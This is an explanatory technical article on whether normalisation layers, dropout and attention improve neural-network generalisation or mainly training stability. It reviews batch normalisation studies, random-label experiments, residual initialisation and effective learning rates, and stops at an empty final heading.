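# Normalisation, dropout and attention: do they improve generalisation or only training stability?

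## The three components and how to separate optimisation from generalisation

Normalisation, dropout and attention are standard parts of neural networks, the trainable functions behind modern image classifiers, translation systems and language models. A neural network passes its input through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer's outputs are called its activations. Normalisation layers bring activations to a standard scale. Dropout sets some activations to zero at random during training. Attention mixes the vectors at different positions in a sequence, in proportions that depend on the input.

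Normalisation, dropout and attention are all credited with making networks easier to train and with reducing their errors on new data. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) claimed both benefits in the abstract of *Batch Normalization*, reporting that the method allowed much higher learning rates and had a regularising effect that in some cases removed the need for dropout. Either benefit can occur without the other, and a test score alone is not enough to distinguish them.

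### Training loss, test loss and the gap

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the network is. For classification the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If $p = 0.9$ the loss is 0.11; if $p = 0.01$ it is 4.6. The training loss is the average over the $N$ training examples:

$$L_{\text{train}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

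Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Gradient descent lowers the training loss by repeating the step $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta)$. The gradient $\nabla L_{\text{train}}$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the step goes the opposite way, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales its length. The full gradient takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample called a mini-batch. *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (Fan, Ma and Zhong, 2019) gives the typical mini-batch size as 32 to 512 examples. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

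Training is stable if the loss doesn't diverge or spike suddenly across a useful range of settings, especially learning rates. Optimisation is broader and covers how fast and how far training lowers the training loss. A model with a single weight $w$ and loss $\tfrac{1}{2}a w^2$ shows why stability depends so much on the learning rate $\eta$. Each step of gradient descent multiplies $w$ by $(1 - \eta a)$, so the weight shrinks towards the minimum if $\eta$ is below $2/a$ and grows without limit if $\eta$ is above it. The more sharply the loss curves, the smaller the largest stable learning rate.

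The test loss is the same average over examples that the network never trained on, drawn from the same source. Generalisation is performance on such examples, and the generalisation gap is test loss minus training loss. Hence

$$\text{test loss} = \text{training loss} + \text{generalisation gap}$$

Fan and colleagues use "generalization error" to mean the test error, while Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, use it to mean the difference between training and test error.

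The identity also holds for the error rate, since that is the average of a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The table uses invented numbers for a baseline network with 80% test accuracy and four modified versions that all reach 85%.

| Network | Training error | Gap | Test error | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12% | 8% | 20% | 80% |
| A | 7% | 8% | 15% | 85% |
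| B | 12% | 3% | 15% | 85% |
| C | 9% | 6% | 15% | 85% |
| D | 14% | 1% | 15% | 85% |

Network A fits the training data better than the baseline but generalises no better. Network B generalises better but fits the training data no better, and Network C improves a little on both. Network D fits the training data worse than the baseline but still performs better on test data, which is typical of a regulariser. A reader who looks only at the last column will conclude that all four modifications improve generalisation equally.

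The identity shows where a gain appears but not what caused it. Suppose a component keeps training stable at larger learning rates, and the larger steps happen to lead to weights that work better on new data. The gain will appear as a smaller generalisation gap, even though the component acted on optimisation.

Regularisation is anything that steers training towards solutions that generalise. Explicit regularisation changes the expected training objective so that it penalises some solutions. The standard example is weight decay, which in its basic form adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Implicit regularisation comes from the training procedure itself. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a linear model $w^\top x$ that has more weights than training examples, so infinitely many settings fit the data exactly. Each SGD step adds a multiple of some training input to $w$, so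 if $w$ starts at zero, it is always a weighted sum of the training inputs. Only one such sum fits every label, and it is the exact fit with the smallest norm, even though the objective does not penalise large norms. A small norm does not fully explain good generalisation, though. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, preprocessing the images cut the test error of this kind of solution from 1.2% to 0.6% while its norm rose from about 220 to 390.

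### What each component computes

**Batch normalisation** works on one activation at a time and compares its values across the mini-batch. If the activation takes the values $x_1, \dots, x_m$ on the $m$ examples of the batch, the layer computes

$$\mu_B = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma_B^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (x_i - \mu_B)^2, \qquad y_i = \gamma\,\frac{x_i - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

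The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Training adjusts the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ along with the weights, so the layer can undo the normalisation if that lowers the loss. The gradient must also flow through $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$. Ioffe and Szegedy explain that if the gradient calculation leaves out the mean's dependence on a constant offset in the layer below, updates can make the offset grow indefinitely while the output and loss stay the same.

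During training an example's output depends on its neighbours in the batch. An activation of 4 becomes 0 in the batch {2, 4, 6} and 1.22 in the batch {0, 2, 4} (with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$). Since SGD draws batches at random, this amounts to noise. At inference, when the finished network processes new inputs, Ioffe and Szegedy want the output to depend on the input alone, and they replace the batch statistics with averages $\mathrm{E}[x]$ and $\mathrm{Var}[x]$ over many training batches. Implementations commonly keep a running average during training, which *BCN* (2023), a paper on normalisation for image classifiers, writes as $\mu \leftarrow \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\mu_B$. Either way the layer becomes

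$$y = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \epsilon}}\,x + \left(\beta - \frac{\gamma\,\mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \epsilon}}\right)$$

This is a fixed linear map: one multiplication and one addition, with constants that no longer change.

**Layer normalisation**, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced, takes its statistics from a single example. For the $H$ values $a_1, \dots, a_H$ in a layer,

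$$\mu = \frac{1}{H}\sum_i a_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_i (a_i - \mu)^2}, \qquad y_i = g_i\,\frac{a_i - \mu}{\sigma} + b_i$$

with a learned gain $g_i$ and bias $b_i$. Other examples play no part, so the layer works with a batch of one and performs the same computation in training and at inference.

**RMSNorm** drops the subtraction of the mean. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, divide by the root mean square alone:

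$$y_i = g_i\,\frac{a_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(a)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^2}$$

With all gains at 1, layer normalisation turns the vector (1, 2, 3) into (−1.22, 0, 1.22) and RMSNorm turns it into (0.46, 0.93, 1.39). The two give identical results when the mean is already zero. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so a linear layer directly before the normalisation can absorb it into its weights. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) uses this to replace layer normalisation with RMSNorm without changing what the network computes. RMSNorm is the usual choice in current language models; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families among those that use it.

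**Dropout** multiplies each activation by a random switch. With dropout rate $p$,

$$\tilde{y}_j = \frac{r_j}{1-p}\,y_j, \qquad r_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p \\ 0 & \text{with probability } p \end{cases}$$

With a drop probability of $p = 0.5$, dropout turns an activation of 2 into either 0 or 4. Dividing the surviving activations by $1-p$ keeps the average at 2, so software can switch dropout off at inference. (An older convention skips the division and shrinks the weights at inference instead.) Each training step drops a new random set of units, which Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) describe in *Dropout* as sampling from an exponentially large family of "thinned" networks. They aimed to stop units from co-adapting, or becoming useful only in combination with particular other units.

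**Softmax attention** operates on a sequence, for instance the words of a sentence, with one vector per position. Learned matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer architecture, define

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

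The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the dimension of each query. The attention logits are the dot products of each query with every key, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. For each query, softmax exponentiates the logits and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The output at each position is the weighted average of the values. In a model that generates text, a mask sets the logits for later positions to $-\infty$, so their weights are zero.

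Attention divides the dot product of query and key by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to help training. If the components of query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues used $d_k = 64$, which gives a standard deviation of 8 before scaling and 1 after it. Logits of (2, 1, 0) produce weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits eight times as large give the first position a weight above 0.999, where the softmax is so flat that almost no gradient passes through it. Attention performs the same computation in training and at inference, computing new weights for each input.

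At inference, batch normalisation applies a fixed map. Where it directly follows a linear layer, this map can be merged into the layer's weights, leaving an ordinary network. Ba and colleagues make the more general point that batch normalisation with fixed statistics only reparameterises the original network, whereas layer normalisation does not. A plain network with the right weights could therefore compute any function learned with batch normalisation or dropout, so these two can only affect which weights training finds. Layer normalisation and attention remain part of the computation at inference, so they may also change which functions the network can express and which it favours (its inductive bias).

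### Tests for where a gain comes from

The most direct experiment is to remove the component, retune the network and train again. The experiment goes wrong when the retuning is inadequate. Batch normalisation permits higher learning rates, so if a researcher removes it and keeps the old rate, the plain network may diverge, which shows only that the rate was too high. A fair comparison searches learning rate, initial weights and weight decay separately for both networks, with the same number of trials for each. Even then, removal measures a total effect. If the best learning rates differ, the result doesn't show whether the component helped by itself or by making the larger rate usable. Removing attention is hardly an option, because the other layers of a transformer treat each position separately and can't carry information between positions.

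Replacing the component with something that reproduces only one of its effects gets closer to the cause. RMSNorm began as a test of this kind. Layer normalisation makes the output insensitive both to a shift and to a rescaling of the weight matrix, and Zhang and Sennrich suspected that only the rescaling mattered. On English-German translation with a recurrent network they obtained these BLEU scores (a measure of overlap with human translations) on two test sets:

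| Variant | 2014 test set | 2017 test set |
|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 21.7 | 23.4 |
| Layer normalisation | 22.6 | 23.6 |
| RMSNorm | 22.4 | 23.7 |
| Division by the Euclidean norm | 20.7 | 22.0 |

RMSNorm matches layer normalisation to within 0.2 BLEU points, and both cut the number of steps to convergence by about half. This is good evidence that re-centring is dispensable, but weaker evidence for the paper's further conclusion that insensitivity to rescaling is the core property. Normalising by the Euclidean norm, shown in the last row, has that property too and does worse than no normalisation at all. The Euclidean norm differs from the root mean square only by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the size of the output evidently matters as well. Test-set BLEU also can't show whether the gain over the unnormalised network came from a better fit to the training data or a smaller gap between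 training and test performance.

One can isolate the generalisation gap by comparing two networks at equal training loss, for example at the checkpoint where each run's training loss falls to 0.3. Any difference in test loss is then a difference in the gap. However, one run may have nearly converged at that point while the other's loss is still falling steeply. Matching on training accuracy is even less precise, because a network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by scaling up its outputs, without changing any prediction.

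These tests need a reliable training loss, and the one that software logs during training is often unreliable. With dropout on, the logged loss comes from networks with randomly chosen units switched off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run logs a training loss of 0.50 and a test loss of 0.45, so the gap appears to be negative. When the training set is passed through the finished network again with dropout off, the loss might be 0.30, which makes the true gap 0.15. This second figure is the evaluation-mode training loss, which is measured on the training set after training, with all noise and augmentation switched off and, for batch normalisation, with the inference statistics in place. Researchers have since applied the measurement to transformers without normalisation layers. A high evaluation-mode loss can mean that optimisation was slow or that a regulariser reduced the fit by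 design, and the figure alone can't distinguish the two. None of these tests measures brittleness, which concerns small or unusual changes to the input.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested whether fitting and generalising are separate, or whether a network that trains easily tends to generalise for the same reason. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. Because the labels no longer had any relationship to the images, a network could lower its training loss only by memorising. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, and training took longer by only a small constant factor, although the researchers had expected it to stall or slow down badly. The table gives accuracies without weight decay or data augmentation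 (training on randomly altered copies of the images). Inception and AlexNet are convolutional image networks, here in reduced versions, and the last row is a plain network with three hidden layers.

| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100.0% | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 100.0% | 82.00% | 100.0% | 10.12% |
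| AlexNet | 100.0% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network | 100.0% | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |

Guessing would score 10%. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% on the test set, again with no retuning. Networks also fitted images of Gaussian noise. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

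The two halves of each row use the same architecture, size, optimiser and settings, and training accuracy is practically identical. Yet Inception's gap between training and test accuracy grows from 14 points with real labels to 90 with random ones. The small gap on real labels must therefore depend on the data, not just on the network and its optimiser. This contradicts a classical explanation that a model generalises because its family of functions is too limited to fit noise. Rademacher complexity, the usual measure of that limitation, measures how well the family can match random labels. For these networks it is near its maximum, where it guarantees nothing about the gap.

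Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) republished the study as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* and concluded that what drives generalisation cannot be the same as what makes optimisation easy. This follows, but it shows only that easy optimisation doesn't suffice for generalisation. A component that eases optimisation may still improve generalisation when the labels are real. In 2022, *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* still found no satisfactory explanation of what drives generalisation.

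In the true-label columns, all four networks fit the training set perfectly, but their test accuracies range from 52% to 86%. Because their training accuracies are equal, this spread is entirely due to differences in the generalisation gap, and most of it comes from the choice of architecture.

Zhang and colleagues also switched off the regularisers of the ImageNet network, on true labels:

| Data augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
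|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 92.18% | 77.84% | 14.34 |
| Yes | No | No | 92.33% | 72.95% | 19.38 |
| No | No | Yes | 90.60% | 67.18% | 23.42 |
| No | No | No | 99.53% | 59.80% | 39.73 |

Without any of them, test accuracy falls by 18 points while training accuracy rises by 7, so regularisation here improves generalisation but worsens the fit to the training data, as in network D above. Test accuracy without them is still 59.80%, far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, and the authors inferred that explicit regularisation may help but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap between training and test accuracy. The top two rows have nearly equal training accuracy. Dropout and weight decay together add about 5 points of test accuracy there, nearly all of it by narrowing the gap, provided that both training accuracies were measured in evaluation mode. The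 effect of dropout alone can't be isolated, because no row on true labels has dropout without weight decay. The regularisers also did little to prevent memorisation, since the network still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels with dropout and weight decay on. AlexNet, however, failed to converge on random labels with weight decay on.

Removing every batch normalisation layer from a small Inception network lowered its CIFAR-10 test accuracy from 85.75% to 82.00%. Both versions reached 100% training accuracy, so the whole 3.75-point drop is a wider gap between training and test accuracy. The network could also memorise random labels just as well without the layers. The test is incomplete, though, because the paper gives only one initial learning rate for the small Inception, 0.1, and reports no separate search for the version without normalisation. Some of the drop may therefore reflect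 a learning rate that suited only one of the two networks.

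## How batch normalisation speeds up and stabilises training

Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network reached 100% training accuracy with or without batch normalisation. On larger problems the layers make much more difference to training. Ioffe and Szegedy trained a bigger Inception network on ImageNet and counted the steps it needed to reach 72.2% accuracy on held-out images:

| Network | Initial learning rate | Steps to 72.2% | Best accuracy |
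|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalisation | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With batch normalisation and other changes | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| With batch normalisation and other changes | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The paper's headline figure, a 14-fold speed-up, comes from the third row. Batch normalisation alone made training about 2.3 times faster. The "other changes" included removing dropout, cutting weight decay to a fifth and lowering the learning rate six times faster during training, so the rest of the speed-up isn't due to the higher initial rate alone. But that rate was usable only with normalisation. When Ioffe and Szegedy tried 0.0075 on the original network, its weights grew until they overflowed.

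### Internal covariate shift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a learning system's inputs. Ioffe and Szegedy applied the idea inside the network, treating the upper layers as a learning system whose inputs are the activations of the lower layers. Every update to the lower layers changes the distribution of those activations, and the upper layers have to readjust. They called this internal covariate shift and argued that it slows training. The shift should do the most harm with sigmoid activation functions, which flatten out for large positive or negative inputs. If the inputs drift into the flat regions, hardly any gradient gets through.

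Ioffe and Szegedy proposed that batch normalisation speeds up training by making the distribution of each layer's inputs more stable. Their direct evidence concerned only the stability. They trained a small sigmoid network on MNIST for 50,000 steps and plotted the distribution of one typical activation in the last hidden layer. The distribution drifted much less with batch normalisation than without. But they never varied stability separately from normalisation, so they couldn't tell whether stability caused the speed-up.

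Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalisation speeds up training by stabilising the distribution of each layer's inputs. They trained three versions of VGG, a convolutional image network, on CIFAR-10: a plain one, one with batch normalisation, and one with batch normalisation followed by random noise. The noise had a non-zero mean and a variance other than one, and both changed at every training step, which made the activations less stable than in the plain network. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the plain one, which suggests that stability is not the reason for the faster training.

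The same noise stopped the plain network from training. So unstable inputs can be harmful, and normalisation seems to protect against the harm, but it doesn't do so by stabilising them. A defender of the original explanation could object that this noise is randomly generated, whereas internal covariate shift comes from updates to the lower layers.

Santurkar and colleagues also measured the shift in a way that addresses that objection. For each layer, they computed the gradient before and after updating all the layers below it. A large difference means that updating the lower layers changed how the layer's own weights should be adjusted. The differences were at least as large in networks with batch normalisation as in plain networks. The contrast was greatest in a 25-layer network without nonlinearities, where the plain version showed almost no shift and the normalised version's two gradients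 were nearly uncorrelated. The researchers devised this measure themselves, and it depends on how far each update moves the lower layers. Still, the normalised networks trained far better despite showing at least as much of the supposed problem. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence against internal covariate shift as the main explanation, at least for the networks tested.

### A smoother loss

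Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother as a function of the weights. As in the single-weight example, a loss that curves less allows larger learning rates, because the gradient stays accurate over a longer step. To test this, they computed the gradient at many points during training, moved various distances along it, and recorded how much the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed nearly a hundred times less in the normalised network.

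They also proved a bound. Let $y$ be the list of $m$ values that one activation takes across a batch, $\hat{y}$ the same list after normalisation and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Write $L$ for the loss of the plain network and $\hat{L}$ for the loss after inserting a batch normalisation layer with scale $\gamma$. Then

$$\|\nabla_y \hat{L}\|^2 \le \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\|\nabla_y L\|^2 - \frac{1}{m}\langle \mathbf{1}, \nabla_y L\rangle^2 - \frac{1}{m}\langle \nabla_y L, \hat{y}\rangle^2\right)$$

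One subtracted term is the part of the gradient that would add the same amount to the activation for every example in the batch, and the other is the part that would stretch all the values away from their mean. Batch normalisation cancels both changes, so neither can affect the loss, and both components disappear from the gradient. A smaller gradient means a smaller Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a function can enlarge a change in its input.

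The bound covers one normalisation layer at one moment of training, with $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ held constant. The factor $\gamma^2/\sigma^2$ reduces the gradient only where $\sigma$ is larger than $\gamma$, which Santurkar and colleagues report is common in practice. A smaller gradient is not an advantage in itself. Multiplying any loss by 0.1 makes all its gradients ten times smaller, and a learning rate ten times larger then produces the same training run. Whether the gradient stays accurate along the step matters more. The paper also has a theorem about this, but it needs further assumptions about the curvature of the loss.

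Santurkar and colleagues then replaced the standard deviation in batch normalisation with other measures of size, such as the average absolute value. These variants trained about as well and smoothed the loss by a similar amount, even though their input distributions shifted more than those in a plain network. This is further evidence against the view that batch normalisation works by reducing internal covariate shift. It is weaker evidence that smoothness causes the faster training, because every network in the study with a smoother loss also had some kind of normalisation.

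### Exploding activations and larger learning rates

In *Understanding Batch Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 to see what goes wrong without normalisation. Each block of a residual network computes $x + f(x)$, where a skip connection carries the input $x$ forward unchanged and the residual branch $f$ adds a correction. With batch normalisation, the network trained at an initial learning rate of 0.1 and finished in 165 epochs. Without it, Bjorck and colleagues had to lower the rate to 0.0001, and training took about 2,400 epochs.

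At higher learning rates, the network without batch normalisation diverged, usually within the first few batches. Bjorck and colleagues found the update at which the loss shot up and applied it in small fractions, measuring the activations in layers 8, 44 and 80. As they applied more of the update, the means and variances grew, becoming orders of magnitude larger in the higher layers than in the lower ones. Batch normalisation stops this growth from building up across layers because each layer resets its activations to a standard scale before passing them on. This works only if the statistics are current. When the researchers recomputed the mean and variance only on every other batch, high learning rates were no longer usable.

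Even before the first update, the plain network's activations grew almost exponentially with depth, and it predicted nearly the same class for every image. Since that class was wrong for most images, their gradients mostly pointed the same way and added up to a very large total. In the normalised network, the gradients from different images largely cancelled. The plain network therefore needed a learning rate small enough to handle a huge gradient component unrelated to the images' content, and that rate was too small for it to learn anything about them.

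Bjorck and colleagues then trained the normalised network at the plain network's learning rate of 0.0001, for the same number of epochs, and it did no better than the plain network. At 0.003, its results fell between those at 0.0001 and 0.1. They concluded that most of the benefits of batch normalisation, including its better test accuracy, come from the larger learning rates it permits. This fits the smoothness account, which offers a reason why larger steps are safe. However, 0.0001 is a thousandth of the normalised network's usual rate, and almost any advantage might disappear at a rate that low. The result also doesn't show that the plain network would have caught up if it could have trained at 0.1.

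### Residual branches at initialisation

De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, traced the difficulty of training deep residual networks without normalisation to the relative size of the two paths through a residual block, the skip connection and the residual branch. Suppose the input to the first block has variance 1. With standard random initial weights, an unnormalised residual branch preserves the variance of its input. Adding the two paths therefore doubles the variance, which reaches $2^\ell$ after $\ell$ blocks, or about $10^{15}$ after 50.

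A batch normalisation layer on the branch keeps the variance of the branch's output at about 1, however large its input is. Each block then adds about 1 to the variance instead of doubling it, so the input to block $\ell$ has a variance of about $\ell$. The branch contributes a fraction $1/(\ell+1)$ of the variance of the block's output, which is half in block 1 but only 1% in block 99. At the start of training, most blocks in a deep normalised network therefore pass on their input almost unchanged, and gradients flow back through the skip connections without much distortion.

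If this is why deep residual networks train with batch normalisation, shrinking the branches by other means should work too. De and Smith removed the normalisation and multiplied each branch by a trainable number $\alpha$ that starts at or near zero, a method they call SkipInit. They trained networks of three depths on CIFAR-10 and searched learning rates from about 0.001 to 4 for each version. These are the best test accuracies, with $d$ for the number of blocks:

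| Version | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| SkipInit, $\alpha$ starts at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| SkipInit, $\alpha$ starts at $1/\sqrt{d}$ | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| $\alpha$ starts at 1 | 93.0% | failed | failed |
| Each block's output divided by $\sqrt{2}$ | 92.4% | 88.9% | failed |

SkipInit also reached training losses similar to those of the normalised networks, so it recovers almost all of the optimisation benefit. The last row shows that preventing activations from exploding is not enough to make the 1,000-layer network trainable. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps the variance constant from block to block, but the network still fails because each branch still contributes as much as the skip connection.

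De and Smith also disputed that larger learning rates are the main benefit of batch normalisation. They trained a 16-layer network with many batch sizes, searching for the best learning rate each time. With small batches, the best rate was about the same for the normalised network, the plain network and SkipInit, and far below the largest rate at which each was stable. Small batches give noisy gradients, and the noise limits the useful step size before instability does. The normalised network still had a lower training loss than the plain one, and SkipInit's was lower still. With large batches, the normalised network used higher rates and outperformed the other two. On ImageNet, SkipInit reached 74.9% accuracy at a batch size of 256, against 75.0% for batch normalisation, but at 4,096 it fell to 70.8% while batch normalisation stayed at 74.9%.

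The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bjorck and colleagues' plain network could use only a tiny learning rate, but De and Smith's deep networks without normalisation trained best at rates of 0.25 to 0.5 once the branches started small. The networks weren't identical, but it seems likely that much of the thousandfold difference in usable rates came from poor initialisation and that normalisation corrected it. However, Bjorck and colleagues also trained their 110-layer network with a single normalisation layer, after the last residual block. This left every residual branch at full size, yet the network trained at a rate of 0.03 and recovered about two thirds of the gain in test accuracy. Branch scaling is probably the main reason batch normalisation makes very deep residual networks trainable, but it can't be the only way to make a 110-layer network train reasonably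 well.

### Scale invariance and the effective learning rate

Branch scaling concerns the start of training. Batch normalisation also changes how training proceeds afterwards, because it makes the network insensitive to the size of the weights before each normalisation layer. Let $w$ be the weights that feed one normalised unit. If we multiply $w$ by a positive constant $c$, the unit's values across the batch are all $c$ times as large, and so is their standard deviation. Normalisation divides one by the other and $c$ cancels. As a function of $w$, the loss $f$ therefore satisfies

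$$f(cw) = f(w) \quad \text{for every } c > 0$$

This property is scale invariance. (The small constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator breaks it slightly, which matters only when the variance is tiny.) Differentiating both sides with respect to $w$, using the chain rule on the left, gives

$$c\,\nabla f(cw) = \nabla f(w), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla f(cw) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla f(w)$$

Larger weights have smaller gradients, as Ioffe and Szegedy already noted in 2015. Since only the direction of $w$ affects the output, what matters is how far a training step turns it. Write $v = w/\|w\|$ for the direction. Then $\nabla f(w) = \nabla f(v)/\|w\|$, and dividing the gradient descent step $w - \eta\nabla f(w)$ by $\|w\|$ gives

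$$v - \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}\,\nabla f(v)$$

The direction of $w$ therefore changes as if the learning rate were $\eta/\|w\|^2$, the effective learning rate that van Laarhoven (2017) derived in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*. One factor of $\|w\|$ arises because the gradient shrinks as $\|w\|$ grows, and the other because a step of a given size turns a longer vector less.

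With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$, a gradient of length 2 gives a step of length 0.2, which turns a weight vector of length 1 by about 11 degrees. If the weight vector has length 2 instead, the network computes the same function, but the gradient has length 1 and the step has length 0.1. The step is now 5% of the vector's length rather than 20%, and turns it by about 3 degrees. Doubling the vector's length therefore cuts the effective learning rate to a quarter.

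The norm changes during training in a predictable way. Differentiating $f(cw) = f(w)$ with respect to $c$, and then setting $c = 1$, gives $\nabla f(w)\cdot w = 0$. The gradient is always perpendicular to the weights, so by Pythagoras

$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = \|w_t\|^2 + \eta^2\,\|\nabla f(w_t)\|^2$$

Without weight decay, the norm can therefore only grow, so the effective learning rate can only fall if $\eta$ stays fixed. This limits the damage from setting $\eta$ too high. If $\eta$ in the example above is 10, a hundred times too high, the first step has length 20 and raises the squared norm from 1 to 401. The effective learning rate then drops from 10 to about 0.025 and training can continue, whereas in a network without batch normalisation such a step could make training diverge.

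Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, proved a formal version of this. With any fixed learning rate for the scale-invariant weights, full gradient descent approaches a point of zero gradient at a rate of $T^{-1/2}$ in $T$ steps, which matches the best known bound for a well-tuned rate. For SGD the rate is $T^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. However, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ still need a suitable learning rate, and a badly chosen rate for the scale-invariant weights still worsens the constants in the bound. A point of zero gradient also need not have a low loss. The proof requires a smooth loss, so it does not cover networks with ReLU.

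Scale invariance complicates the smoothness measurements too. Differentiating once more shows that the curvature of the loss at $cw$ is $1/c^2$ times the curvature at $w$. A normalised network can therefore have a smoother loss just because its weights are larger, even though it computes the same function. Comparing the smoothness of a normalised and a plain network is meaningful only if the comparison accounts for the size of their weights and steps.

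### What weight decay does in a normalised network

Weight decay can't regularise a scale-invariant network in the usual way, because shrinking the weights makes the penalty arbitrarily small without changing the function. Van Laarhoven pointed out that weight decay instead raises the effective learning rate by reducing the norm of the weights.

The growth of the norm and the decay eventually balance. If each step multiplies the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay, it removes about $2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2$ from the squared norm. The gradient adds $\eta^2 G^2/\|w\|^2$, where $G$ is the typical length of the gradient at norm 1. Setting the two equal gives

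$$\|w\|^4 = \frac{\eta\,G^2}{2\lambda}, \qquad \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2} = \frac{\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}}{G}$$

At this equilibrium each step turns the weight vector by an angle of about $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, both common values, that is 0.01 radians, or a little over half a degree. Only the product $\eta\lambda$ matters, so halving the learning rate while doubling the weight decay should change very little in the long run. (Van Laarhoven's paper prints the effective rate as $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, apparently a slip, since his conclusion that $\eta$ should vary as $1/\lambda$ requires the product.)

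His experiments on CIFAR-10 support this. Test error was roughly constant along lines of equal $\eta\lambda$, and when he rescaled the weights to length 1 after every update, the strength of the weight decay hardly mattered unless it was very large. Other experiments support the same account. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), the effective learning rate of a 32-layer residual network fell by nine tenths in the first 50 epochs without weight decay, but stayed roughly constant between scheduled reductions with it. *Norm matters* (2018) reports that a VGG network trained without weight decay reached similar accuracy to one trained with it when its learning rate schedule reproduced the same effective steps.

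Li and Arora (2019) proved in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning* that training a normalised network with weight decay is equivalent to training it without weight decay while the learning rate grows exponentially. In the simplest case, SGD without momentum, one can replace weight decay by multiplying the learning rate by $(1-\eta\lambda)^{-2}$ at every step. The weights then grow enormously, but the rising rate compensates and their directions follow exactly the same path. With the values above and batches of 128 on CIFAR-10, the rate would rise by about 4% per epoch, or roughly fiftyfold over 100 epochs. Li and Arora trained networks successfully on schedules of this kind, which would make training fail in an unnormalised network.

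The effective learning rate explanation is the best established of these, because it follows from the layer's definition and needs no assumption about what the network has learned. It also applies to layer normalisation, where the relevant norm is that of the whole weight matrix rather than one unit's weights. For Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent size, van Laarhoven derived an effective rate of $\eta/\|w\|$ instead of $\eta/\|w\|^2$. Researchers still draw on this theory. For example, *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), which concerns reusing learning rates across models, cites Li and Arora's paper.

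### The alchemy dispute

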